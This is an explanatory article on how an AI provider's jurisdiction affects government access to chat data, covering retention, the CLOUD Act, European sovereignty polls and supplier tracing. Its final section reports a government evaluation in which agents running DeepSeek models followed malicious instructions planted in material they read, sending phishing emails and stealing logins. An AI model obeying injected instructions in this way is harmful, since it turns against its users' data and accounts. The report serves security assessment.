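# Choosing an AI provider by jurisdiction, and what it means for surveillance risk

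## What an AI provider holds, and how a state can reach it

Choosing an AI provider by jurisdiction means considering which governments could make the company hand over what its customers type, and weighing that alongside price and quality. An AI provider is a company that runs a model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, and lets customers use it over the internet. A state has jurisdiction over a provider if it can legally give the company orders it must obey, because the company is incorporated there, has owners or staff there, or does business there. Private users choose by jurisdiction when they avoid a Chinese chatbot, as do governments when they restrict which suppliers their ministries may use.

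IMD's *More than tech* (2025), an article by two professors at the Swiss business school, describes a European executive who tried the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and uninstalled it after seeing a warning that everything had to operate under Chinese law. The professors ask whether Europeans who use ChatGPT are already operating under American law. They are, but knowing that alone tells a customer little about risk, which depends on what the company holds and what each state can do to get it.

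### One prompt, from the device to the model and back

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) gives an example of what people tell chatbots. A user writes that he has had headaches and nausea for three weeks, is terrified that it is serious, hasn't told his wife because her mother is ill, and can't afford a specialist until next month.

The provider has a good deal of information about this man before he types a prompt. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which covers ChatGPT, lists his name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history. When he opens the page, OpenAI also receives his IP address (the number that identifies his internet connection), the time, and his browser and device, and it works out his rough location from the IP address. If he connects his phone's address book, OpenAI also receives the details of people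 who may never have used the service. All of this is non-content data, which shows who used the service, when and from where, but not what he wrote.

When a user sends a prompt, the provider's servers receive its content over an encrypted connection, including any attached files, images or recordings. An assistant that acts for its user receives more content. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists screen content, call and message logs, the addresses of web pages open in the browser, and cookies that hold login information for other websites. Someone who asks Gemini to book an appointment with a specialist may therefore give Google more data than someone who only asks about headaches.

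Companies other than the provider may also collect data about users and their conversations, and a state could seek it from them too. To see what chatbot sites disclosed about the conversation and the person, *Tracking Conversations* (2026) recorded the web traffic of 20 sites while a test user submitted a prompt from a fresh account. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes how a tracker, which is code that reports a visitor's activity to an outside firm, can obtain both the user's email address and the subject of the conversation.

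The model then generates an answer, which the provider usually stores with the prompt. Google also lists chat summaries and the model's intermediate "thinking steps" among the data it collects. If the user has turned on a memory feature, it keeps facts from earlier chats, such as that this man is short of money, and uses them to shape later ones. OpenAI treats deleting a conversation and deleting a memory as separate actions, so a user who wants both gone has to delete each one.

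Safety review produces further records. Anthropic's *How do you store my data?*|

*How long do you store my data?* gives the retention periods for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic keeps a chat for up to two years if automated systems flag it as breaking the rules, and keeps the scores those systems assign for up to seven years. Google uses human reviewers and keeps the chats they review for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity, though it disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them.

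### What deletion removes

A state can obtain stored data only while it still exists, so how long a provider keeps data matters as much as what it collects. OpenAI and Anthropic commit to removing deleted chats from their systems within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and keeps temporary chats for 72 hours.

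Training on user chats creates copies that last longer. Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) reports that six leading American companies use user inputs to train their models. If a user allows training, Anthropic may keep their chats in de-identified form for up to five years.

Businesses can often buy "zero data retention", under which the provider does not store prompts or answers. Since 9 June 2026, however, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero retention (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Its reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these copies, and a small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a logged process. When customers use the models through Amazon's Bedrock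 service, the copies stay in Amazon's cloud, so how a customer buys access affects which company holds the data.

A court can also suspend deletion. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright suit by the New York Times ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. As OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains, the order covered deleted consumer chats but left zero-retention customers untouched, because there was nothing to keep. The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to save new logs as of 26 September 2025, while requiring OpenAI to go on preserving logs it had already set aside. No government had asked for the data in that case. Still, it seems to us the clearest

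 public example of a 30-day promise giving way to a legal command.

### Why the provider can read the conversation

Messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp also pass private text through a company's servers, but the company cannot read it. The sender's device scrambles the message, the platform forwards the scrambled version, and only the recipient's device holds the key that restores it (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*). A government that demands the message from the platform gets unreadable text.

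With a chatbot, the recipient is the provider's own computer. The model needs readable text because, as Knodel and colleagues point out, it could not extract anything meaningful from an encrypted prompt or produce a useful answer. The encrypted connection therefore protects the prompt only on its way to the provider. As a result, according to heise online's *Confer*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta can read along if necessary.

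Exceptions include small models that can run on the user's own device, and special hardware that can process data in a sealed area the machine's owner cannot inspect. Confer, a chatbot from Signal founder Moxie Marlinspike, is meant to prevent its operator from seeing conversations.

### Chat logs compared with search history

Search engines have held revealing records for decades, but a message to a chatbot can reveal more than a search. Christakis compares the long message about headaches with the search "symptoms headache nausea". Both disclose a health concern, but the message also discloses the man's fear, his marriage, his mother-in-law's illness and his finances.

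Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages. They then removed messages in which users stated their own demographic traits, and asked an AI model to guess those traits for 1,057 people from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket.

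The data also included Google and YouTube histories for 212 of the Indian participants. Chat logs were better at exposing age, education and voting preference, while search queries were better at exposing religion and income. These results support the usual claim that chat logs reveal more than search history, but only for some traits.

The model mistook half of the women for men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. An agency that profiled people this way would learn accurate information about some of them but would also be wrong about others.

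### Three ways to get the data

*The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026), a July article on the law and security site Lawfare, lists the ways the American government can reach data. The same list works equally well for other states.

**Compelled disclosure** is a legal order that makes a provider hand over data it holds or controls, such as a police warrant for the headache conversation. The rules often differ for content and non-content data. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) requires a warrant or equivalent before it gives American police a user's content, but accepts a subpoena, which is generally easier to obtain, for non-content data. Under the same policy, authorities can ask OpenAI to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and then for 90 more, while they prepare their case.

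**Compelled assistance** is a legal order that makes a provider help with continuing surveillance, usually in secret. Deleting old chats limits what a disclosure order can yield, but it doesn't protect future chats, which a compelled assistance order can require the provider to copy as they arrive.

**Interception** is collection from networks or devices without the provider's help, so neither the provider's lawyers nor its retention policy can limit it. Encryption in transit is the main obstacle, but it is imperfect. Ben-Gurion University's *Hackers can read private AI-assistant chats even though they're encrypted* reports that an eavesdropper could recover answers from the encrypted traffic of every major chatbot except Google's. The research dates from when chatbots had been widely available for little more than a year, so it is evidence that such traffic can leak, not that today's services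 do.

### Losing the service is a separate risk

A cut-off is a state order, or a provider's own decision, that ends or degrades a customer's access to a service. Chavez calls the state's power to do this the "kill switch" and its power to obtain data the "long arm". He complains that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, conflated the two at a press conference in June 2026, when she promised that nobody would have a kill switch over Europe's critical systems and also criticised an American law about access to data.

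The American powers to cut off AI services and to demand data rest on different laws and apply to different things. Cut-offs come mainly from sanctions and export controls, as in the order that briefly withdrew two Anthropic models from foreigners in June 2026. They apply to American inputs, such as chips, models and software updates, while demands for data apply to data that an American company can reach. A French bank that runs a French chatbot on American chips might keep its conversations out of Washington's reach and still be exposed to a ban on new chips. Encrypting stored files can frustrate a demand for data but cannot keep a service running after a cut-off.

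### A server in Frankfurt

Suppose an American company serves its German customers from a data centre in Frankfurt. The data residency, meaning the physical location where the company stores or processes the data, is German. But an American order goes to the company, and if staff in California can retrieve the files, the company can comply without anyone travelling to Germany. Chavez states the general rule that American legal process can reach any data an American company can reach.

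German authorities also have power over the Frankfurt site, so moving data there can give a second state power over the data without removing the first state's.

The company legally responsible for a user's data can be in a different country from the servers that hold it. OpenAI Ireland provides ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area, and foreign police who want data from that company must normally go through Irish legal process. But OpenAI's European privacy policy also provides for processing and storing data on servers in the United States, so a contract with the Irish company does not settle which governments can obtain a user's conversations.

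### Five questions to ask of any state's law

Surveillance laws differ in vocabulary and structure, so they are hard to compare clause by clause. A customer can find the differences that matter most to them by asking five questions.

1. **Who can the state compel?** A law may reach only companies established in the country, or any company that does business there. It may cover the chatbot's developer, the cloud company that rents it computers, or both.
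2. **Whose data does the law cover?** Some powers apply to everyone. Others apply only to foreigners abroad, who may have weaker protection than the state's own citizens.
3. **Who authorises the order?** It could be a judge, a minister, a prosecutor or the agency that wants the data. The answer may change with the kind of data, as with OpenAI's separate requirements for content and non-content.
4. **Does the order stay secret?** OpenAI undertakes to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or an exceptional circumstance such as an emergency applies. A gag order can postpone that notice or prevent it altogether.
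5. **What remedy does the target have?** A user may be able to challenge the order in court, complain to a regulator, or do nothing at all. Providers sometimes contest orders themselves, which may be the only challenge available while the user knows nothing about the demand.

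## Why people, firms and governments fear different states

Before asking those five questions, a customer has to decide which state's laws to examine. The best state to start with is the one that poses the greatest risk, considering both how much damage it could do with the customer's conversations and how likely it is to get them. That state varies by customer and often isn't the one with the worst reputation.

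### Individuals and the state that can arrest them

A government can arrest, prosecute or deport people on its own territory, but can rarely do so to people abroad. A shopkeeper in Lyon who asks a chatbot about undeclared income has more to fear from French tax inspectors than from Chinese agencies, even if the Chinese agencies could read the chat more easily.

This leads to the argument that a foreign provider may be safer. Suppose a journalist is investigating corruption in her country's interior ministry. If she uses a domestic chatbot, the police can order the company to hand over chats that may name her sources. If her provider has no office, staff or business in her country, the police have to ask the provider's government for help. That takes time, and the government can refuse. The foreign government could read her chats itself, but it probably has little interest in them and cannot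 arrest her.

The same reasoning applies to a migrant without papers in the United States, whom American authorities can deport and French ones can't. It holds only if American authorities can't compel the provider, and they may be able to compel a French company that does business in America. For a political exile, the dangerous state is often the one they left. It may be able to punish relatives who stayed behind, so a chatbot from that country would be about the worst choice.

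An anonymous commenter on Sahwa's *8 in 10 Europeans don't trust US, Chinese firms with data*, a post on the forum site Lemmy, wrote that they did not trust China at all, but trusted it more than the United States because it had "no stake in me as a foreigner". Another user replied that China plays the long game. That is a fair objection, because a student of no interest today may be a defence engineer in ten years, and an intelligence service could use old chats to blackmail or recruit them.

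Governments also share data. Under mutual legal assistance treaties, police in one country can ask another country's authorities to collect evidence. Intelligence partners such as the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) exchange much of what they gather. A British activist who leaves a British provider for an American one may therefore gain little. British police would find it harder to get her data from a Chinese provider, but she would have no realistic way to challenge what Chinese agencies did with it.

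Travel can undo the advantage as well. Someone who criticises a distant government while using that country's chatbot could be arrested if they land there, even just to change planes. Providers keep some chats for years, so the risk extends to later trips. And if border officers or local police get into a phone with the chat app open, they can read the chats wherever the provider is based.

The argument is strongest for people whose main threat is their own government and whose provider answers to a state that doesn't cooperate with that government. This describes some dissidents and local journalists, but the argument applies poorly to defence engineers.

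Europeans in general seem to worry more about foreign companies. *8 in 10 Europeans don't trust US, Chinese firms with data* (O'Regan, 2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 6,698 people in six EU countries, which the pollster Cluster17 conducted for Politico and the consultancy beBartlet. About 84% did not trust American technology companies to handle their personal data responsibly, and 93% did not trust Chinese ones. Just over half (51%) trusted European companies, and 45% trusted their own national governments. The poll covered technology companies in general rather than chatbots. Opinion varied by country. In Poland, 38% trusted American firms, while in Germany 91% did not.

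### Firms have several secrets to protect

A company may need to guard different data against different states. For trade secrets, such as a chemical process or the terms of a bid, the main worry is a state that might pass them to a competitor. For confidential client data, the state to worry about depends on the client. A law firm defending a bank against American prosecutors should be wary of an American provider, but the same provider may suit the firm's work for another client in a dispute with a Chinese state company.

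Large firms can split their work between AI providers by jurisdiction. Professors at IMD give the example of LVMH, the French luxury group, which works with Alibaba for its operations in China. They consider this appropriate for local use but a problem for anything global.

Regulatory liability is a threat from the firm's own authorities. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for the most serious breaches, which include unlawful transfers of personal data abroad. A French insurer may therefore avoid a foreign chatbot even if it doesn't believe any foreign agency is interested in its customers.

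German firms seem to worry more about legal problems than about who gets their data. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, commissioned a telephone survey of 604 firms with at least 20 employees. In *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Bitkom, 2025), 53% named legal uncertainty among the biggest obstacles to using AI and 48% named strict data protection requirements. Fewer, 39%, feared that data would fall into the wrong hands, which could mean hackers or competitors as well as governments.

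Austrian information and consulting firms were also more concerned with control than with a provider's nationality, according to a survey by WKO (2026), the country's economic chamber. Control over their own data was "very important" to 76%, while 44% said the same of having a cloud or computing provider in Austria or the EU.

### Governments have to consider their allies

A government has only foreign states to fear, including friendly ones, because its own police are no threat to it. The first danger is espionage. A trade ministry's prompts, for example, could reveal how much it would concede in a negotiation. The second is coercion, in which another state threatens to cut off a service to win a dispute. Even without a threat, a government with no alternative supplier may concede in advance.

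The ally that worries European governments is the United States. Euronews (2026) quotes an expert who linked American threats against Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, to a public campaign in Denmark called Danmark Skifter. After Washington briefly withdrew two Anthropic models from foreigners in June, Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* that the United States had shown it could use an AI "kill switch".

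IT之家's *欧洲加速摆脱美国云服务依赖* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, quotes an executive at T-Systems, Deutsche Telekom's IT arm, on customers' growing fear of service interruptions. Her examples were the International Criminal Court, which she said lost access to Microsoft services for a time, and American limits on exporting some AI models. Denmark's state railway, Swiss federal bodies and German public broadcasters have written sovereignty requirements into recent tenders, partly to depend less on foreign jurisdictions.

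Avoiding an ally's technology also has risks. IO+'s *EU wants to exclude U.S. tech. Defense warns of risks* (2026) reports that the European defence sector is uneasy about plans to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sensitive uses.

### What buyers say they want

Pollsters often ask about "digital sovereignty", which roughly means being able to run one's technology without depending on another state's goodwill. Their results differ enormously, and question wording explains much of the difference.

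A poll for BSA (2026), a software lobby with American and European members, gives one of the lower estimates of how much people care where a technology provider is based. YouGov asked 5,355 adults in France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland to name up to two factors that mattered most when choosing a provider. Quality was the choice of 44%, while 43% picked price and 43% data security. Only 8% picked "if the provider is headquartered in the EU or an allied country". That figure was 14% in Germany and 4% in Spain (YouGov, 2026).

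That wording makes fear of foreign states hard to detect. Someone afraid of American surveillance could well have chosen "data security", and many people would count the United States as an allied country. When respondents were asked in a second question to assume that all providers follow EU rules, 60% favoured a free choice of provider regardless of where it is headquartered. But that assumption sets aside the main concern about an American provider, which is that it might receive an American order that conflicts with those rules.

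At the high end, 58% of Europeans in a 2026 Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, said they would switch to an EU provider even if it cost more, according to ICTbusiness' *2026 EU Report Shows Digital Progress, Urges Closing Structural Gaps*. Respondents could say this without having to pay the higher price. The European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026) cites the poll as firm support for a more autonomous digital Europe, which is the Commission's own policy.

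Proton, which also has an interest in the answer because it is a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and storage, surveyed 3,000 consumers in Britain, France and Germany. TechRadar reports that 45% said they would actively avoid businesses that store customer data with American firms. A YouGov poll described by Scott (2026) in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* is perhaps the most useful of these, because it distinguished what people wanted from what they thought possible. Nearly two-thirds thought replacing American services was a good idea, but they were divided on whether it was realistic.

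Business surveys show a strong preference for local suppliers. The research firm Xerfi surveyed 700 decision-makers in four countries for Namirial, an Italian seller of electronic signatures. *Souveraineté numérique : les entreprises françaises privilégient les solutions européennes* (Essirart, 2026) reports that the share who considered a product's European origin important ranged from 58% in Spain to 67% in Italy.

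In Bitkom's 2025 survey, which was specifically about AI, the provider's country of origin mattered to 88% of the German firms. The survey asked firms to classify each country as preferred, acceptable or out of the question (Bitkom, 2025). Germany was a preferred source for 93%, the United States for 51% and China for 18%. No firm would consider Russia.

A year later, Bitkom's *Zum Digital-Gipfel* (2026) put the German figure at 96%. But IT Finanzmagazin's *Bitkom-Umfrage* (2026) reported that 64% of firms would not accept any drawbacks in return for German AI.

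### What they actually use

German firms that use AI mostly use American products. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026) surveyed 603 firms by telephone in the summer of 2026 and asked which AI applications they used, allowing several answers. Among firms that use AI, 76% named ChatGPT, 35% Microsoft Copilot and 28% Google's Gemini. Just 2% named DeepSeek, and none named Mistral, the leading European developer.

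All three American products had gained at least six percentage points in a year. Over roughly the same period, firms became less keen on American suppliers. In a survey by Bitkom (2024), 64% preferred the United States, though that survey covered only firms using or planning to use generative AI. The figure was 51% in 2025, and Bitkom reported a further decline in 2026.

DeepSeek's 2% is not proof that firms act on their fear of China, because Mistral did even worse and few German firms are likely to fear French intelligence. The numbers are also small. Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026) found that 57% of surveyed firms use AI, so 2% of those users is about seven companies. By contrast, one in five startups uses Chinese models, according to Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Some may be running downloaded open-weight models on their own hardware, which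 need not send any data to China.

Private users show the same gap between what they want and what they use. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026) reports a survey of 1,003 people in Germany. It found that 72% thought the country too dependent on American AI and 67% would have liked to use a German one. Yet 71% of AI users used ChatGPT, 8% DeepSeek and 4% Mistral's Le Chat. Some also used AI for sensitive subjects, with 44% seeking advice on personal questions and 34% on health.

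In another Bitkom survey, 34% of 1,004 people said they had at some point deliberately chosen a European digital service or device over a foreign one. Only 6% used European AI, however, and 55% thought changing to European providers was often too much effort (Bitkom, *Große Mehrheit wünscht sich digitale Technik, Software und Services aus Europa*, 2026).

The cloud market has moved slowly too. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold more than 70%, according to a draft EU law that IT之家 cites. A strategist at the German host IONOS said fewer than 10% of the company's sovereignty talks with public bodies end in a contract. Projects often take 12 to 24 months.

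The stated fears can still be sincere. A firm may dislike its exposure to American law but conclude that losing the best model would be worse.

### Which fear is behind the choice

A European might prefer a European provider for at least five reasons: fear of surveillance, legal compliance, fear of being cut off, support for local industry and national feeling. In the Eurobarometer, 50% of respondents said greater security and reliability would encourage them to switch, 49% said better protection of personal data, 39% clearer rules, 33% less dependence on non-EU countries and 30% support for the EU economy. Concern about surveillance could explain either of the top two answers, but so could concern about ordinary hacking.

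Fear of foreign governments does not seem decisive, because many buyers look at where a provider's servers are instead of who can compel the provider to hand over data. In Bitkom's *Unternehmen wollen Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026), 97% of firms said server location mattered when they chose a cloud provider, although US authorities can compel an American company to retrieve files from Frankfurt. Individuals can be just as mistaken about their exposure. In a Proton survey described in TechRadar's *Brits are turning their backs on US Big Tech*, 57% of British respondents believed that Gmail was very or somewhat private.

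Compliance explains more of what firms do, but it has little to do with a private person's choice of chatbot. In the Xerfi survey, 89% of decision-makers in France and 70% in Spain named the GDPR as a regulatory priority for the coming years. Google told Reuters that newer EU rules on financial technology and cybersecurity had also made customers examine who controls their data and systems.

Fear of a cut-off best explains the timing of the surge in demand for self-hosted software and sovereign clouds. Nextcloud, which makes office software that customers can host themselves, says demand has grown about fivefold since Donald Trump's second term began, and T-Systems reports that demand for its sovereign cloud has more than quadrupled since mid-2025. The CLOUD Act, the American law that lets authorities require a company to hand over data it stores abroad, dates from 2018, so it cannot explain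 the surge by itself.

Proton's survey of 1,500 people involved in business technology decisions found similar concern. The Drop Times' *Proton Survey Finds 74% Concerned About Losing US Tech Access* reports that 74% worried that an American provider could disable a critical service. Proton sells a product for that emergency. Still, fewer than half of the businesses had a tested and documented continuity plan, according to TechRadar's *75% of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch*.

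Industrial policy also plays a part. In Bitkom's 2025 survey, 51% of German firms wanted the government to promote German AI providers. Yet the European Commission did not insist on purely European technology when it awarded sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million in April 2026. Four European-led groups won, but one of the suppliers involved is S3NS, a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales.

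National feeling is the hardest motive to measure, because respondents can describe it as concern for security. The German firms' ranking of countries gives some idea of its strength. Although the GDPR applies in both countries, 93% of the firms preferred a German AI provider and only 38% a French one. France also ranked below the United States, which is hard to explain by fear of American surveillance.

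## Finding every company and state behind an AI service

Several companies, often in different countries, may handle a single chatbot conversation, although people usually judge the chatbot's nationality by the company whose name is on it. A state could order any company that can read the conversation to hand it over, so a customer who wants to know which states could get the data has to find all of these companies first.

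### Tracing a service, layer by layer

The customer should ask whether the company at each layer can read the conversation and which states can order it to disclose what it reads. It is easiest to start with the contract and work towards the technical suppliers.

1. **The contracting company.** The terms of service name it, and it can depend on where the customer lives.
2. **Its parent and sister companies.** Company registers and annual reports usually show who owns the contracting company. A foreign parent may be able to obtain the data even if the local company does all the work.
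3. **The model developer.** A developer whose model the customer buys through another company may never receive the prompts. In older terms for models sold through cloud providers, Mistral AI, the French developer, said it could not access customers' data there.
4. **The cloud host.** This company rents out the computers that run the model. The customer should note both its nationality and the location of the machines.
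5. **Resellers and subcontractors.** In meinGPT's *Security & sovereignty*, a chatbot reseller lists its suppliers. It runs OpenAI's models partly through Microsoft in Sweden and France, and Claude and Gemini through Google in Frankfurt.
6. **Staff with administrator access.** A state may be able to put pressure on an employee who can open stored chats, even if the employer is foreign.
7. **Whoever ships updates.** A company that cannot read conversations today might be able to after it changes the app. The customer should find out who can install updates without their approval.

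Some of this information is hard to get. In its European privacy policy for private users, OpenAI lists the types of supplier it shares data with, such as hosting and customer service companies, but doesn't name them. Businesses can often get a list of named subcontractors, though it may be incomplete. *Understanding the CLOUD* (2018), a guide by the law firm Skadden, warns that a business may not know that its cloud supplier subleases hosting from someone else or has a sister company in America.

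### The American control test

The CLOUD Act covers data in a provider's "possession, custody, or control", even if the provider stores it abroad or has another company store it.

The act does not define those words. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"*, examined how American courts had interpreted the same phrase in rules on evidence. They distinguish legal control, such as a parent's right to direct its subsidiary, from day-to-day control, which depends on who handles the data. Strong evidence of either is usually enough, and weaker evidence of both can be enough when combined. But courts don't all apply the test the same way (Global Data Review, 2019).

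An American parent that owns all of a foreign subsidiary almost certainly controls the subsidiary's data. The University of Cologne concluded in a legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry that an American court could order the parent to make a German subsidiary hand over data, and could punish the parent if it refused. Control is less clear when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary. Hemmings and colleagues, borrowing from American banking law, suggest that a 25% stake might be enough and that a stake below 5% probably would not be, but these limits are not settled.

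A subsidiary does not automatically control its parent's data. Suppose a French AI company has a small subsidiary in New York. A court would consider whether the New York staff receive the parent's data in the ordinary course of business, and whether the same people run both companies. Hemmings and colleagues describe a case in which a court ordered an American subsidiary to produce documents held by its German parent, because the two shared managers and the subsidiary had obtained such documents on request before. If the New York staff routinely open French customers' chats to fix problems, the French company has a weak defence against a similar order.

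Contractors can also have control of records they don't own. An American firm that regularly processes a British client's records, for example, may have to produce them. A court is much less likely to find control if the firm's contract allows access to a database that it has never opened. In EU privacy law, a "controller" is the company that decides why and how to process personal data, so a supplier that isn't a controller in Europe can still have control in the American sense.

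### When a foreign company falls under American jurisdiction

A company's control over records matters only if the United States has jurisdiction over that company. It clearly has jurisdiction over companies incorporated there, and a foreign company's American branch can also give it jurisdiction. In the 1980s, prosecutors investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, for records at its branches in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank argued that foreign secrecy laws prohibited disclosure, but an appeals court upheld the subpoena.

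A foreign company with no office in the United States may still fall under American jurisdiction because of its business there. Courts look at the nature, quantity and quality of its contacts with the country, according to the US Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World*. *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, a memo for the Dutch government by Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022), lists relevant facts, including whether the company sells or advertises to Americans, uses American servers, or blocks visitors with American IP addresses.

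Lawyers differ on how much American business puts a company within reach of US law. CMS's *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, another law firm's paper, treats any European company that sells to American customers as within reach. Ramos and colleagues say only that it might be. They explain that the case has to relate to the company's American activities, unless the company is so active in the United States that it is effectively at home there. On that reading, a French chatbot company with customers in Texas might have to disclose a Texan's chats but could resist an order for a Lyon shopkeeper's.

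The narrower reading is closer to the Justice Department's own account, but a provider would still have to argue the facts of each case. Ramos and colleagues say a European company can be certain of staying out of reach only if it has no American parent, does no business in the United States, and has no American affiliate with control over the data. They also advise against giving American nationals access to the data, advice that Pinsent Masons' *Dutch memo addresses US CLOUD Act reach in Europe* calls controversial. Few leading AI developers would give up the American market to meet these conditions.

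Other countries make similar claims. Belgian courts have required Yahoo and Skype to produce data because they offered services in Belgium, whether or not they had an office there. In April 2024, Canadian police obtained an order for account data linked to four IP addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The servers belonged to OVHcloud, a French cloud company that many Europeans choose in order to avoid American law.

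OVHcloud argued that its Canadian subsidiary could not access the data and that disclosure would break French law. Prosecutors replied that the French parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada, according to privacylawyer.ca (2025). An Ontario judge ordered disclosure in September 2025, and OVHcloud applied for a review. France had already secured the data and was willing to send it through official channels, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*, so the dispute was about whether Canadian police could bypass the French authorities.

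### OpenAI's American and Irish companies

Which OpenAI company serves a user depends on the user's location. Under OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI Ireland serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, while an American company, OpenAI OpCo, serves most others, including users in London. Business contracts are divided the same way, but in OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) the Irish company also signs on behalf of its affiliates, so a contract with it can involve other OpenAI companies.

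Foreign police normally have to use an Irish legal process that involves an order authorised by a judge. There are exceptions for emergencies, and the company may sometimes answer a foreign order directly if Irish and EU law allow it.

The Irish company offers much less protection from the American government. OpenAI keeps some European users' data on American servers and shares personal data with affiliates, including any company that controls OpenAI Ireland. An American prosecutor could therefore argue that OpenAI's American company already possesses the data, or can get it. OpenAI's policy specifies which of its companies officials should approach, but it cannot limit an American court's powers. When OpenAI announced the move to Ireland, experts quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* saw it as a significant step towards GDPR compliance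 but still had questions about American influence.

### Five services traced

The table applies the same method to five ways of using AI. It covers compelled disclosure and assistance, not interception, and assumes the customer is in Europe.

| Service | Who supplies and hosts it | Who can read the chats | States with the clearest power to demand them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app | DeepSeek, on servers in China | DeepSeek and possibly its subcontractors | China |
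| DeepSeek weights on an American cloud | An American cloud company, in a region the customer picks | The cloud company, but normally not DeepSeek | The United States and the country where the servers are |
| The same weights, self-hosted | The customer | The customer's own administrators | Any state with jurisdiction over the customer |
| An American model in a European cloud region | Often an American cloud company, on European servers | The cloud company, and the developer if the contract allows it | The United States and the country where the servers are |
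| Mistral's Le Chat | Mistral, with American subcontractors | Mistral and some of its subcontractors | France, and the United States through the subcontractors |

The first three services can use the same model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Prompts entered in DeepSeek's app go to a Chinese company. If Amazon or Microsoft runs the weights instead, the prompts go to an American company and DeepSeek has no access to them. A bank that runs the weights on its own machines in Munich need not send prompts to either country, though German authorities can still order it to produce its records. If the bank has an American parent, American authorities may be able to as well.

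An American model run in a European cloud region is in the same position as the Frankfurt data centre described earlier. It might satisfy a data residency rule without putting the data beyond American law.

Le Chat is the hardest of the five to trace. It is covered by Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), and Mistral is a French company, but the independent directory Europe Alternatives lists several American suppliers on its page *Mistral AI*. Google Cloud hosts data, in Ireland by default. Cloudflare handles connections to the chat site and decrypts them on arrival, so its machines can process readable text. Other American suppliers on the list matter less. Vercel and Netlify, for example, serve Mistral's marketing site, where users don't enter prompts.

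American authorities could order one of these suppliers to hand over data, but they might approach Mistral first. Justice Department officials told Hemmings and colleagues that their policy was to seek evidence from the data's owner where possible, not from a supplier. Approaching Mistral would raise the question of whether its American business gives the United States jurisdiction over it.

Supplier lists also change. Mistral had handled personal data on Google Cloud only in Ireland, but in February 2025 it added the United States. *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* (Schneider, 2025) reports that Mistral changed its notice rules at the same time. It had promised to tell customers about any change to its subcontractor list, but now it would tell them only when it added or replaced a subcontractor. Google was already on the list, so using Google in a new country would not trigger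 a notice.

Customers who build on Mistral's models can now choose to have them run in Europe or the United States, but Mistral AI still allows limited data transfers to subcontractors. Anyone relying on the European option should check the current list of subcontractors and their locations in Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?*

So a conversation with a French chatbot can be more exposed to American legal orders than one with a Chinese model running on the customer's own server. Mistral's models can also be self-hosted, which would remove most of that difference.

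### What remains risky when Chinese weights run locally

Running a Chinese model locally keeps prompts away from its developer, but it doesn't change how the model behaves. The weights cannot send data anywhere by themselves, but the software around them can, especially if the model acts as an agent that browses the web, reads email or runs commands.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested downloaded DeepSeek weights on its own servers for its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It placed malicious instructions in material that AI agents would read while working. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents using leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. An outsider could exploit this weakness to take data from a self-hosted system without help from DeepSeek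 or the Chinese state. The center is part of a government that promotes American AI. DeepSeek has also replaced the tested models since then, so the ratio may not hold for newer ones.

Censorship can also be built into a model's weights. The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives more often than American models did. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused about 36% of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. Such censorship matters little to a firm that uses a model to sort invoices, but a newspaper or foreign ministry could get a distorted answer without noticing.

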